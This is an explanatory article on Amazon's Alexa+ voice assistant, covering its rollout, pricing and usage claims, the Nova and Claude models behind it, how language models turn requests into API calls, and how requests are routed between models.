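# The Amazon Nova and Anthropic Claude models behind Alexa+

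## What Alexa+ is and what Amazon announced in February 2026

Alexa+ is the current version of Amazon's voice assistant. People talk to it through Echo smart speakers, televisions and some cars, or type to it on a website and in a phone app. It answers questions, plays music, runs lights and thermostats, and books taxis and restaurant tables. Amazon unveiled it in February 2025 and opened it to every customer in the United States on 4 February 2026. It succeeds classic Alexa, which Amazon had run since 2014. The main difference is that Alexa+ uses large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on text that also power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of these models are from Amazon's Nova family, and others are Claude models from Anthropic, an AI company in which Amazon has invested billions of dollars.

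### From classic Alexa to Alexa+

Amazon launched Alexa with the Echo speaker and had sold more than 20 million devices by 2017. Goldman (2024) described the software in *How Amazon blew Alexa's shot to dominate AI* as a collection of small machine-learning models and thousands of hand-written rules. These turned an "utterance" (Amazon's word for a spoken question or command, such as "turn on the lights") into an action. Staff wrote many of the replies in advance. Daniel Rausch, Amazon's vice president for Alexa and Echo, recalled in a 2026 interview, *Amazon Rethinks Alexa for the LLM Era*, that comedy writers had helped build a database of jokes.

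By 2024 Amazon reported that it had sold 500 million Alexa devices, and Amazon (2025) has since put the number in existence at more than 600 million. The number of people using them is much less certain, since a household can own several speakers and not use all of them. In *Amazon turns to Anthropic’s Claude for Alexa AI revamp*, a Reuters report from August 2024, Bensinger wrote that Amazon did not disclose how many customers were active and cited a Bank of America analyst's estimate of roughly 100 million. Two months earlier, Goldman wrote of hundreds of millions.

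OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It could hold a conversation on almost any subject, while most Alexa customers were using theirs as a kitchen timer and trivia machine, according to *Amazon unveils its long-awaited AI version of the Alexa voice assistant* (Day and Gurman, 2025). In March 2023, Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, reportedly called the existing assistant "dumb as a rock". Amazon first responded that September, when its devices chief, Dave Limp, demonstrated a conversational mode that customers would start by saying "Alexa, let's chat". Amazon never fully released it. The company had aimed to release a test version in early 2024, but the software was not ready, and the launch slipped by about a year. Some early testers thought it was worse than ChatGPT, and others complained that it droned on. Day and Gurman reported that some Alexa gadgets stopped working in internal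 tests.

Limp's successor, Panos Panay, presented Alexa+ in New York on 26 February 2025. According to *Enough chit-chat*, TechRadar's interview with Rausch, Amazon had by then spent 18 months rebuilding the architecture and had kept it compatible with 97 percent of the devices already in use. Early access began in March 2025. TechRepublic's *Amazon Expands Alexa+ AI Assistant to All US Users After Yearlong Rollout* (2026) reports that customers had to join a waiting list or buy a newer Echo to get in. In January 2026 Amazon opened Alexa.com to everyone in the early-access programme, and in the middle of that month it began upgrading Prime members automatically, according to Android Authority's *Amazon users now have three ways to access Alexa Plus*. The general US release followed on 4 February, ahead of other countries. As of July 2026, Alexa+ was fully available in Canada but still in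 early access in Britain, Brazil, Mexico and five countries in continental Europe.

### Price and usage

US customers can get Alexa+ in three ways. Members of Prime, Amazon's subscription for fast delivery and video, have unlimited use on all devices at no extra charge. Non-members can pay $19.99 a month for the same access. They can also use a free text chat on Alexa.com and in the Alexa app, which has usage limits that Amazon has not published.

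Prime costs $139 a year in the United States and includes Alexa+, which alone costs $19.99 a month, or about $240 a year. Hardly anyone has a reason to buy the assistant by itself, so the $19.99 price serves mostly to put a value on something Prime members get free. Amazon therefore collects no separate fee for most heavy use, however much that use costs to serve.

Amazon reported that the launch went well. In its launch post, Amazon (2026) wrote that tens of millions of people had joined early access and were interacting with Alexa+ more than twice as much as with the old assistant. Rausch told TechCrunch's Perez (2026), in *Alexa+, Amazon’s AI assistant, is now available to everyone in the U.S.*, that customers held two to three times as many conversations as before and that the share who switched back to classic Alexa was in the low single digits. Music streaming rose by 25 percent after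 customers upgraded. Rausch told TechRadar that smart-home requests were up by more than half, and he told GeekWire that 76 percent of what people do with Alexa+ "is not possible with any other AI".

Nobody outside Amazon can check these numbers, and some of them would look good even if the product were mediocre. An assistant that asks follow-up questions generates more exchanges per errand, and for most of the year before launch, the users were people who had joined a waiting list or bought a new speaker to get it. The low rate of switching back is better evidence, though Amazon gave no exact figure. Perez noted that Amazon had released nothing on how many people used the booking and errand-running features, which it advertises most.

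When Amazon (2026) announced new Echo devices on 28 October 2026, it wrote that "hundreds of millions of customers are using the new Alexa experiences". The plural "experiences" could include products other than Alexa+. Three days later Constantin (2026), in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*, reported Amazon's figure of over 400 million users in a year for Alexa for Shopping, a shopping assistant that Amazon also offers in its store's website and app. Amazon may well be counting those shoppers, and if so, the October number is a poor guide to how many people speak to Alexa+ at home. The clearest figure for Alexa+ itself is still the "tens of millions" from February.

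### The architecture statement

Amazon's launch post describes the technology behind Alexa+ in one sentence. Amazon wrote that Alexa+ is "built on an entirely new architecture powered by large language models" and that these models come "from both Amazon Nova and Anthropic".

An LLM writes its output one token at a time, where a token is a short word or part of a word. Each token requires another round of computation, so a long answer takes more time and money to produce than a short one. Engineers call the process of running a trained model "inference", and companies that sell it often charge by the token.

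An LLM by itself only produces text. To dim a lamp or set a reminder, software must send an instruction to another program through its API (application programming interface), the set of commands that program accepts. In a technical article accompanying the 2025 unveiling, Amazon gave the example of a customer who wants to make a lunch reservation and let a friend know about it. Alexa+ has to make the booking through one API and then send a text message through another, with the correct details in each. Amazon groups such APIs, with the instructions for using them, into components it calls experts.

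All of this adds latency, the time between the end of a request and the response, which a voice assistant's customer hears as silence. One person who knew the project told Bensinger that early versions of the new Alexa, running on Amazon's in-house software, sometimes took six or seven seconds to acknowledge a prompt and reply. Amazon wrote of an "inherent tension" between accuracy and speed.

Nova is a family of models that Amazon unveiled in December 2024. The Decoder, citing a Business Insider report from July 2026, wrote that Amazon had stopped actively developing most of the line but kept it online for existing customers. Amazon's newest in-house model, released on 1 December, is called Ergo (Amazon, 2026). Claude is Anthropic's family of LLMs. Alexa+ reaches it through Amazon Bedrock, a service that the cloud-computing division Amazon Web Services (AWS) also sells to outside businesses.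 In its guide to the Nova models, Amazon (2026) describes Bedrock as a managed service that offers models "through a single API", so developers can send requests to different companies' models in much the same way. The catalogue also includes models from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to the third-quarter results that Amazon (2026) published in October.

Amazon's launch sentence does not name any model versions. "Claude" covers a range of models. The October results list four recent ones, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and nothing in the launch post indicates which Claude models Alexa+ was using in February. Amazon also gave no shares of traffic, so its phrase "from both" would be accurate whether Claude handled 90% of requests or 1%. Nor did the company publish the rule its software uses to pick a model. A year earlier, it had written that a routing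 system matches each request with "the best model for the task at hand", and AWS's *Next-Generation Personal Assistant* has similar wording about the "right specialized model or AI service". Neither explains what makes a model the best or the right one.

Amazon edited the launch post on 1 September 2026, saying the change was to describe the price tiers better. The current wording may therefore differ from that of 4 February, but the substance seems unchanged. Press reports from launch day give the same three tiers, and Neowin's *Amazon takes on ChatGPT as Alexa+ rolls out to all U.S. users* already described an assistant built on Nova and Anthropic's technology.

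Amazon had already named Nova and Claude as the models behind Alexa+ when it unveiled the product in February 2025. Anthropic announced at the time that Claude models were "helping power" it. Anthropic said that teams from the two companies had worked together closely "throughout the past year", and that Mike Krieger, its chief product officer, had led a group responsible for bringing the full benefit of Claude to the product. It also mentioned Claude's resistance to jailbreaking, the use of prompts crafted to get around a model's safety limits. Neither company disclosed which model versions Alexa+ used or what share of traffic each handled. The February 2026 announcement was about who could use Alexa+ and what they would pay. At the level of detail Amazon offers, the models were the same as at the unveiling.

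### Where the evidence comes from

What Amazon leaves out, others have tried to fill in, and the quality of what they found varies.

Amazon's statements include blog posts, financial results and interviews with executives such as Rausch. Amazon knows how Alexa+ works, and a public company takes a risk if it makes plainly false claims about its products. Its statements are therefore good evidence for simple facts, such as Claude's use in Alexa+. They are much weaker evidence for comparative or vague claims, because Amazon chooses what to count and what to call it.

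Reporters have also relied on anonymous sources who worked on Alexa. Goldman spoke to more than a dozen former employees, and Bensinger to five people with direct knowledge of the strategy. Amazon's later launch of the product allows a rough check of what Bensinger's sources told him. They said in August 2024 that the new Alexa would use Claude, and Anthropic confirmed this six months later. They also expected a release in October 2024 at $5 to $10 a month. Neither the date nor the price turned out to be right, though they had warned that plans could change. Insiders seem to have been more reliable about what engineers were already doing than about what executives would decide.

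Some former employees told Goldman in June 2024 that privacy concerns had kept Alexa's teams from using Claude. An Amazon spokesperson called that false but declined to provide evidence of how the new Alexa used Claude. Anthropic later described a collaboration that ran through most of 2024, which supports Amazon's denial. The former employees may have been right about the months before they left but out of date by the time they spoke to Goldman.

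Leaked documents avoid some of these problems because their writers were addressing colleagues to get work done. Del Rey (2024), a reporter at Fortune, obtained an internal memo from November 2024, three months before Panay went on stage, in which employees described the new Alexa's latency as a critical shortcoming. More recently, Business Insider reviewed planning documents for Moonraker, a proposed Alexa agent that would complete several connected tasks from one request. The chips for it could cost more than $100 million in 2026, according to Android Authority's *Amazon's next Alexa upgrade could handle complex tasks* (2026). Documents like these can contain figures that Amazon would not publish. But a memo records one team's view in one month, often during an argument over money or deadlines, and the public usually sees only the passages a reporter chose to quote.

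## What language models replaced in Alexa and what remained

In Alexa+, LLMs now work out what a customer wants and which software should do it. The connections that carry out the request, for example to Spotify or to a light bulb, are often the same as before, and Amazon still runs classic Alexa on some old devices. Amazon's executives nevertheless tend to describe Alexa+ as completely new. In Automated's *Daniel Rausch on How Alexa Was Rebuilt for the AI Era* (2026), Rausch called it a "total rearchitecture" and described classic Alexa as a "rules-based system", which is a fair description only of the part that LLMs replaced.

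### How classic Alexa handled a request

An Echo speaker listens for a wake word, usually "Alexa". Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* explains that the device does this itself by looking for sounds that match the word's acoustic pattern, and normally sends no audio to Amazon until it finds a match. Amazon's servers, which have more computing power, then check the recording again. If they don't find the wake word, perhaps because someone on television said "Alex", they stop processing the audio. Otherwise, software turns the recording into text. The FAQ describes these steps for Alexa in general, including Alexa+, so this stage seems to have changed little in the rebuild.

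Alexa then has to turn the text into an instruction that a program can carry out. *Just ASK* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2017), a paper by Amazon engineers, explained how classic Alexa did this for skills, the voice apps that outside developers could write for it. A developer first listed the skill's "intents", the things a customer might want from it. Each intent could have "slots" for the details, much as a function in a program has parameters.

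The paper's example is a horoscope skill with an intent called GetHoroscope, which has slots for the star sign and the date. The developer also supplied sample sentences, such as "what will the horoscope for {Sign} be on {Date}". When a customer asked what the horoscope for Leo would be on Friday, the software chose GetHoroscope, put "Leo" and "Friday" into the slots, and sent the result to the developer's web service, which looked up the horoscope and returned text for Alexa to read aloud. If a customer left out a detail, Alexa could ask for it, such as the destination when someone said "get me a cab".

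Classic Alexa had two methods of matching a sentence to an intent. The deterministic method compiled the developer's sample sentences into a recogniser that was certain to catch every sentence on the list. The statistical method used models trained on those samples to make a best guess about wordings that nobody had listed, and by 2017 some of these models were neural networks. Calling the old system "rules-based" is therefore a little misleading, because it used plenty of machine learning. Its main limit was that the models could only choose among intents that somebody had already written down.

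Customers also had to know which skill they wanted. They could say "open Twitter" and then give a command, or name the skill and the command in one sentence. While a skill was running, the customer could not use Alexa's other abilities. Kumar and colleagues acknowledged that isolating skills made conversation less natural, but they did it so that a badly made skill could not spoil Amazon's own features. They credited the decision with attracting developers quickly. Alexa had 13 skills at its launch in 2014 and more than 25,000 by November 2017.

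Customers learned to phrase their requests to Alexa carefully in order to get a result, a habit that people at Amazon call "Alexa speak". In The Verge's *Amazon’s Panos Panay on the long road to Alexa’s AI overhaul* (2025), Panay recalled that colleagues demonstrating the new assistant kept using Alexa speak, and that he had to tell them to talk normally. Customers of classic Alexa ask for an eight-minute timer, but with Alexa+, Panay said, they only need to mention that they are making a ramen egg.

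### How Alexa+ handles one

Panay told The Verge that simply swapping Alexa's "brain" for an LLM would have made the assistant long-winded and broken everything else. Customers had spent years connecting lights, speakers and music accounts to Alexa, and those connections had to keep working. Amazon therefore used the LLM to work out which API call a sentence required.

The most detailed public account of how this works is a talk that three Amazon employees gave at AWS's re:Invent conference in 2025. The speakers were Brittany Hurst, who manages AWS's relationship with Amazon's devices division, Sai Rupanagudi, who leads the product team for Alexa AI, and Luu Tran, an engineer who worked on Alexa+. Kazuya published a machine-made transcript of the talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, so the gist is more trustworthy than the exact words. Another version, for example, has a camera pointing at a "football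 field" instead of a dog's food bowl.

Someone feeds Rupanagudi's dog, Daisy, while the family is at work, and a camera from Ring, Amazon's home-security brand, points towards her food bowl. Rupanagudi asked Alexa+ to tell him if Daisy is not fed by noon, and he now gets a notification on any day when the feeder doesn't come.

The short request leaves out much of the information Alexa+ needs. After recognising the words, Alexa+ has to retrieve the fact that Daisy is a golden retriever and find out which cameras the household owns. Then the LLM makes a series of choices.

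It starts by choosing the expert, the component that will handle the request. Tran named three candidates, for reminders, notifications and calendars. The notification expert might seem right because Rupanagudi wants to receive a notification. The request also resembles a reminder because it involves a set time, and a calendar entry because it concerns a daily event. But an ordinary reminder would go off at noon whether or not Daisy had eaten, and a calendar entry would only record that she was due a meal. Tran did not say which expert Alexa+ chooses, though he used the reminder expert when he returned to the example later in the talk. He thought choosing the expert was probably the hardest and most important step, because the system can hardly recover from a mistake there.

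Next, the LLM chooses one of the expert's APIs, here the one that creates a reminder. It then has to identify the parameters the API needs and find a value for each. Tran listed the parameters. The values below follow from Rupanagudi's description, except for the wording of the message, which is invented.

| Parameter | Value for Daisy |
|---|---|
| When to go off | Noon |
| Condition | The camera has not seen Daisy eat that day |
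| How often | Every day |
| Who receives it | Rupanagudi |
| Message | "Daisy hasn't been fed yet" |

The result looks much like classic Alexa's output, with the API corresponding roughly to the intent and the parameters to the slots. Kumar and colleagues expected the models to go out of date quickly, so they kept the format of the final instruction separate from the model that produced it. Engineers could then put in an "arbitrarily complex" model and still send developers the same kind of instruction. An LLM is such a model, though more complex than anything they had in 2017.

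The LLM lets Alexa+ handle requests that nobody at Amazon listed in advance, such as a sentence about a hungry dog. A single request can also involve several experts, which the isolation of skills used to prevent. Panay told The Verge that he once asked for a slideshow of photos of Mary with music. The photos expert found the pictures and called the music expert, and the slideshow started in under two seconds. When he then asked for something Mary would like, the music changed. He said classic Alexa could call only one API at a time.

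The speakers did not fully explain the Daisy example. Creating the reminder takes a moment, but software then has to watch the video every morning and recognise a particular dog eating. Rupanagudi did not describe that software. If any part of this process fails, he may not notice, because he also gets no reminder at noon when Daisy has been fed.

### Why small errors add up

Tran warned that errors compound when one choice depends on another. Amazon has not published its error rates, but an invented number shows the effect. Suppose that the LLM picks the right expert 97% of the time. Suppose also that, whenever everything so far is right, it has a 97% chance of getting the API right, then the parameters, then their values. The chance that all four are right is

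0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.885,

or about 88.5%. Roughly one request in nine goes wrong, even though each step looks reliable by itself. To get all four right 97% of the time, the LLM would need about 99.2% at each step.

Four is also a low count. The reminder for Daisy has five values. If each value is a separate choice, the request involves eight choices, and at 97% accuracy for each, the chance of getting them all right falls to about 78%. A request that needs two API calls, such as booking lunch and texting a friend about it, also involves eight choices, even if the values for each call count as one choice.

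Classic Alexa had this problem too, since it could mishear a word, choose the wrong intent or fill a slot incorrectly. But a customer who opened the horoscope skill by name had already chosen the right software, which left Alexa only a few intents to choose from. People may never notice how much naming skills helped accuracy, because they remember it only as a nuisance. With Alexa+, the LLM has to choose the software.

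Mistakes are also more serious in Alexa+ than in a chatbot. A chatbot user can ignore a poor answer or ask again, but Alexa+ might turn on the wrong light or buy the wrong tickets. Tran thinks playing the right music on the right speaker most of the time isn't good enough.

### More instructions, worse results

When the LLM chose the wrong API call, Tran's team first tried to fix it by adding examples to the prompt, the text the model receives along with each request. Each example paired something a customer might say with the correct API call. This worked at first, but as bugs came in and the engineers kept adding examples, accuracy went down.

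Tran gave several reasons for this. The model began to follow the examples too closely and to apply special cases where they didn't belong. He called this overfitting, though the term usually describes a fault in training and these examples were only in the prompt. A long prompt also made the model more likely to lose track of something important, and examples that fixed different bugs could contradict each other. The team eventually removed many of the examples.

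The mistake is understandable for people who had spent years on classic Alexa. When a skill missed a sentence there, a developer could add it to the samples, and the deterministic recogniser would match it from then on. With an LLM, each new example can change how the model handles every other request.

Facts about the household caused similar trouble. The model needs a list of the customer's lights to turn them on, but that list lowered accuracy when the customer asked for music. Tran compared the work to squeezing a balloon, because a fix for the smart home would cause a problem somewhere else. The engineers couldn't leave out the household facts, because a model without the right facts may invent them. Tran gave the example of a model that behaves as if a home with 5 speakers had 67 and "plays" the music on a speaker that doesn't exist.

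The system should supply only the facts that matter to a request, but it has to identify roughly what the request is about before it can select them. It could choose the expert first, with little household information in the prompt, and then add the list of lights or speakers. Tran did not say whether Alexa+ does this. He described a long process of trial and error over what to include, and said that summaries of earlier material helped.

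Changing the APIs worked better than explaining them to the model. The team redesigned them so that the model could tell what each one was for without an example. After that, Tran said, accuracy fell when the prompt included correct but redundant instructions, such as a line telling the model to use an API for creating reminders when the API's name already made that clear. The engineers also merged groups of small APIs into larger ones, mainly for speed. By the arithmetic above, this should also improve accuracy, because the model has fewer choices to make.

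All of this is believable, partly because the engineers were describing their own mistakes. But Tran gave no accuracy figures, so the harm from an extra example could have been large or barely measurable. He said the early models were less capable than those available by the time of the talk. Newer models may cope better with a crowded prompt, so some of this may no longer apply.

### Three ways to act

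Once Alexa+ has worked out what to do, it can act through an API, operate a website, or hand the task to another company's agent (an AI system that carries out a task in several steps). Rausch described these options in VentureBeat's *Rebuilding Alexa*, and Amazon demonstrated all three when it unveiled Alexa+.

Alexa+ carries out most tasks through APIs. *Introducing AI-native SDKs for Alexa+* (Yoshitake, 2025), a post on Amazon's developer blog, announced a kit for companies that wanted to connect their APIs, starting with reservations, home repairs and local activities. By July 2026 the kit had grown to six categories, according to Amazon's *Overview of the Category SDK*. For five of them, including restaurant reservations and food ordering, a company connects its service to commands that Amazon has defined in advance. Amazon also supplies the conversation around the booking, including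 the follow-up questions. An Alexa+ customer can phrase a request for a table in any way, but the exchange that follows has a structure set by Amazon, and in that respect it resembles a classic skill.

The sixth category, ride booking, uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for presenting a company's tools to an AI model. A company that already has an MCP server, the program that offers its tools in this format, can connect it to Alexa+ without converting everything to Amazon's own commands. Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026) lists Lyft, Canva and Virgin Atlantic among the first brands that would use MCP with Alexa+ later that year. Amazon still recommends its own predefined commands to companies that need the lowest latency.

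In February 2025, Amazon said Alexa+ would learn to use websites as a person does, as a fallback for the many companies that have no API outsiders can use or whose API doesn't cover everything a customer might ask for. In Amazon's example, a customer needs an oven repaired. Alexa+ goes to Thumbtack, a marketplace for tradespeople, finds a suitable repairer, logs in, arranges the visit and then reports back.

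Amazon calls this navigation "self-directed", but it is probably less free than that suggests. The kit that Yoshitake announced lets website owners define the steps Alexa+ will take on their sites. This is sensible, since a known path is easier to test than a free search of the web, but it means that Thumbtack helps decide in advance what Alexa+ can do on its site. It is also unclear how much customers use the feature. Amazon's main page about Alexa+, updated in July 2026, still describes the oven repair in the future tense, though that wording could be left over from 2025. The new tools Amazon announced that month all rely on structured connections rather than web pages.

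The reason may be reliability. Amazon sells a service called Nova Act for building agents that operate a web browser, and Amazon (2025) advertised "breakthrough 90% reliability" for the workflows that early customers had built with it. The figure is not for Alexa+, and Amazon does not define success in its announcement, but it gives an idea of the state of the art at the end of 2025. If a step that succeeds 90% of the time followed the four choices in the example above, the whole request would succeed a little under 80% of the time. That may be fine for a business that automates paperwork if an employee checks the results, but Amazon promises Alexa+ customers that they won't need to supervise.

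Alexa+ uses other companies' agents for tasks in which Amazon has no particular expertise. At the 2025 unveiling, Rausch showed it working with Suno, which turns a short description into a song with vocals and lyrics (Amazon, 2025). Rausch told VentureBeat that an outside agent can work with Alexa+ even if it runs on a different model. Using outside agents was the least developed of the three options in early 2025. Yoshitake described it as a vision that was "taking shape", and only one of the two examples in the announcement, Suno, was another company's agent. The other was a maths tutor that Amazon had built itself with APIs from Wolfram, a maker of mathematical software.

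### What Amazon kept

At re:Invent, Hurst said the challenge was to rebuild Alexa "without breaking a single existing integration". Amazon seems to have managed this for the big services. Yoshitake wrote that Amazon had rebuilt the software behind music and smart-home skills while keeping the interfaces developers used. In the same announcement, a Spotify executive said Amazon had shielded Spotify from the overhaul. So a customer can now say that a room is dark, and Alexa+ will brighten it through an interface that the lamp's maker may have adopted years earlier.

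Amazon's example of a washing machine shows how the old and new parts fit together. A parent wants a football shirt deep-cleaned but has read on the label that it needs a cold wash. The LLM matches the request to the right one of the machine's 30 cycles, a cold-water enzyme cycle with an extra rinse and a low spin. The machine still receives a setting, as it would if someone had pressed the buttons.

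Smaller developers had a different experience. Lowpass reported in *Amazon’s Alexa+ plans worry voice developers* that classic Alexa had 160,000 skills by early 2025 and that many of them would be missing from Alexa+ at first. An Amazon spokesperson responded that Alexa+ would support the "vast majority" of skills "that customers use". Both statements can be true if most skills have hardly any users. Developers who wanted Amazon to consider an existing skill for Alexa+ had to fill in a form. Aiir, which makes skills for radio stations, told clients on its support page *Skills on Alexa+* that their skills did not seem to work on upgraded devices.

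The old interfaces did not guarantee that every smart-home device would keep working with Alexa+. In October 2025, a customer described a problem with a home-automation controller called ISY in the forum thread *ISY skill will soon no longer work at all on Alexa+*. Alexa+ still carried out every command, but followed each one with a warning that the device would stop working with Alexa on 4 November because its skill had not been upgraded. This is one person's report, and the skill's maker may have updated it in time. Amazon has kept at least some of the older skills, since its *Access Your Skills with Alexa+* directs customers to a list called "Original Alexa Skills".

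Alexa+ also kept Routines, which are automations that a customer sets up once, such as turning on the lights and reading the weather forecast at seven every morning. Rupanagudi listed them among the features that had to keep working throughout the change. Amazon reported in July 2026 that people who upgrade set up twice as many Routines, probably partly because Alexa+ customers can create one just by describing it. A language model is useful for turning a loose description into a trigger and a list of actions. Running the finished Routine doesn't require understanding language, so an LLM would only add a chance of error at that stage. Amazon has not said whether it uses one there. Amazon's *Deprecated Features* records that the company withdrew its Alexa Routines Kit for developers in May 2026 in favour of "custom tasks and custom triggers".

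Amazon also kept using conventional machine-learning models, which are smaller than LLMs and each do one narrow job. Tran's simplest example was "Alexa, stop". An LLM could handle it, but he thought that would be overkill. He also described a feature that lets parents email a school schedule to Alexa+ as a PDF and later ask when homework is due. With an LLM, the system would have to work out when the schedule was relevant and put the whole document into the prompt, which takes time, so Amazon trained a specialised model instead. In Kazuya's other transcript, Tran says this isn't a case for such a model, but in both versions he says in the next sentence that Amazon trains many models "in this way", so the "isn't" is almost certainly a transcription error.

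Classic Alexa is still in service. Amazon's *Compatibility of Alexa+ with Alexa Built-in Devices* lists products that cannot run the new assistant, including the first two generations of the Echo, the first Echo Dot and the Fire 7 tablet. These devices keep the original version even if their owner has upgraded to Alexa+, so a household can have both.

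## How a model is chosen for each request

Amazon's software has to choose an LLM for each Alexa+ request before the model can interpret it. This choice, called model routing, affects how good the response is, how long the customer waits and how much Amazon spends. Amazon has described the goals of its routing but has not published the method. However, its engineers have talked about the options they had, and research on other companies' routers gives some idea of how well each is likely to work.

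### Two decisions with one name

Amazon uses the word "routing" for two decisions. In the re:Invent talk that Kazuya transcribed, Tran used it for choosing an expert, such as whether the reminder or calendar expert should handle Daisy's lunch. In its February 2025 technical article, Amazon used it for matching "each customer request" with a model, which was meant to balance accuracy and speed.

Either Nova or Claude could pick the reminder expert, so the choice of expert doesn't show which model Alexa+ used. The choice of expert and the choice of model probably affect each other, though. An LLM selects the expert, so Alexa+ must already be using some model before it identifies what the request is about. Amazon could use the same LLM for that step every time, or it could have a cheaper program sort the requests first. Once Alexa+ has selected the travel expert, for example, it could use a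 model that is good at travel for the remaining steps. Tran did not explain how Amazon handles this.

It is also unclear whether Alexa+ chooses only one model per request. Amazon's wording suggests it does, but Tran said that each choice in the Daisy example involves running an LLM, so different models could do different steps.

### What "over 70 models" means

Rausch told Automated in June 2026 that Alexa+ has "over 70 different trained models in it". He said that Amazon trains them differently and relies on them for "different parts of the infrastructure", so the figure does not mean that 70 LLMs compete for each request. He also said that parts of the system enforce guardrails, which are checks on what Alexa+ may say or do. Alexa+ has several LLMs as well as conventional models, such as the one for school schedules, and AWS's phrase "specialized model or AI service" covers both kinds.

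The count may also include several versions of the same model. Tran's team took general models from their suppliers and fine-tuned them, which means training them further on examples of a particular job. If Amazon fine-tuned one Nova model for ten jobs, Rausch could fairly count ten trained models.

He gave no breakdown, so it is unclear how many of the 70 models are LLMs. Most of them probably do different jobs. A model that screens for dangerous requests, for example, would run whether Nova or Claude wrote the reply. The router may therefore have only two or three models to choose from for any one decision.

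When the interviewer asked how Amazon kept up with new models, Rausch suggested looking at the Bedrock page to see which ones Alexa+ used. That page lists the models AWS sells, which are far more than Alexa+ needs. He also said that customers don't care about the model and that Amazon decided early on not to make them choose. This is reasonable for simple requests, such as turning on a light, but it means that a customer who gets a poor answer can't ask for a stronger model, and that outsiders can't easily test the routing by sending the same request to each model.

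### The options Amazon's engineers described

Tran said that Amazon decided early to build Alexa+ around several models, partly because the first ones were not very capable and the team wanted to be able to replace them. The engineers then found that they could keep this flexibility in the finished product, because Bedrock let them switch the underlying model "at runtime", while the system was serving customers.

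Exchanging models at runtime is different from choosing one for each request. An engineer could move all music requests from one model to another while the system is running, without any software judging individual requests. Tran spoke of finding the right model for "the right use cases", which would fit a fixed table that assigns one model to reminders and another to open-ended conversation. Amazon's phrase about matching "each customer request" suggests a choice based on the individual request, though looking up each request in a table would arguably count.

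The cheapest option is to use no LLM, as Tran recommended for "Alexa, stop". Earlier in the same talk, he had given that command as an example of an LLM computation that Amazon would not want to repeat, so Amazon may have used an LLM for it at some stage. Skipping the LLM works only if the software can identify simple requests. For example, "stop telling me about the dog at weekends" begins with the same word as the simple command "stop", but it requires changing a reminder.

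For requests that need an LLM, Alexa+ can call one suited to the job, or send the request to several in parallel and use one of the answers. Tran said the system might take the fastest, the most accurate or the cheapest. To take the most accurate, the system needs some way of judging the answers, and taking the cheapest saves little if Amazon has already paid to run all the models. Tran acknowledged that parallel calls use up capacity and processors. They can still be worthwhile for speed, for instance when Alexa+ starts acting on a small model's guess while a larger model checks it. He said Amazon ended up with a combination of techniques, but didn't say which it uses for which requests.

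Amazon also hasn't disclosed whether the router is itself an AI model. Its 2025 article describes "a sophisticated routing system using state-of-the-art models", including Nova and Claude. This could mean that the system sends requests to those models or that it uses them to decide where requests go. Amazon hasn't said what information the router receives, whether a conversation stays with one model, or how much cost affects the choice. Cost clearly has some effect. Tran listed processor costs and capacity among the things his team had to balance, and Amazon has since moved requests from Claude to its own models to save money, according to Business Insider documents summarised in TechNews' *亞馬遜重整 Alexa+ 架構，逐漸用自家模型取代 Anthropic Claude 以壓低 AI 支出* (2026).

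### Quality, cost and delay in one formula

A common way to make this kind of decision is to give each model a score and use the one with the highest:

score = predicted quality − λ × cost − μ × latency

Predicted quality is the estimated chance that the model will handle this particular request well. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much quality the company would give up to save one unit of cost, and μ (mu) sets how much it would give up to save one second. Many routers use the formula without the latency term, according to *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026). In *LLMRouterBench*, a large comparison of routers, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) knew of none that explicitly balanced quality, cost and latency. They also found that two models with similar accuracy and cost took an estimated 32 seconds and 262 seconds on the same set of tasks, which shows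 why latency deserves its own term.

Amazon has not said that it uses this formula, but an example with invented numbers shows what any such rule has to do. Suppose a small model costs 1 unit per request and takes 0.3 seconds, while a large one costs 10 units and takes 1 second. For a command to turn on a light, the small model's quality is 0.98 and the large model's is 0.99. For a request to plan a trip, the values are 0.60 and 0.90. Let μ be 0.1.

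| Request | λ | Small model | Large model | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.005 | 0.98 − 0.005 − 0.03 = 0.945 | 0.99 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.840 | Small |
| Trip | 0.005 | 0.60 − 0.005 − 0.03 = 0.565 | 0.90 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.750 | Large |
| Trip | 0.04 | 0.60 − 0.04 − 0.03 = 0.530 | 0.90 − 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.400 | Small |

The light command would go to the small model even if cost didn't matter, because the large model's extra 0.01 of quality doesn't make up for the longer wait. For the trip plan, the choice depends on λ. The large model's quality is 0.30 higher, but it loses 0.07 for being slower and costs 9 more units, so it is chosen when 9λ is less than 0.23, or λ is below about 0.026.

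Someone in the finance department could raise λ from 0.005 to 0.04 without changing either model, and the chance of a good trip plan would fall from 90% to 60%. Customers would notice only that Alexa+ had become worse at planning holidays.

How Alexa+ divides its work between Nova and Claude is disputed. In an email about this, an Amazon spokesperson wrote that Alexa+ "is always using the best model for each task", according to a CNBC story carried by NBC Miami. If "best" means the highest score, the statement is true in the example at both values of λ, even though the large model is best for the trip at one value and the small model at the other. The statement therefore gives little information about which model Alexa+ uses for a given request.

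### A router that Amazon sells

Amazon has published much more about Bedrock's Intelligent Prompt Routing, a router it offers to other businesses. AWS's *Understanding intelligent prompt routing in Amazon Bedrock* explains that a business picks two models, makes one the fallback, which handles requests by default, and sets a threshold for switching to the other. For each prompt, the router predicts how good each model's response would be, without running either model. It uses the other model only if the predicted improvement meets the threshold. For example, if Claude Haiku is the fallback and the threshold is 10%, the larger Claude Sonnet gets the prompt only when the router predicts that its response will be 10% better.

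The difficult part is predicting how good a response will be before it exists. To do this in *IPR*, Amazon's Feng, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) collected about 1.5 million prompts, along with responses from the models in each family. A reward model, an AI model trained to grade responses roughly as people would, scored every response. They then trained a much smaller network to predict the score from only the prompt and the name of the model responding.

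Their router finds the highest predicted score, discards any model that falls too far below it, and uses the cheapest of those that remain. The customer sets a tolerance for how far below is acceptable. For the trip plan above, a tolerance of 10% requires a quality of at least 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81, which rules out the small model with its 0.60. A tolerance of 40% lowers the minimum to 0.54, so the router chooses the small model. The tolerance works much like λ but is easier to explain to a customer.

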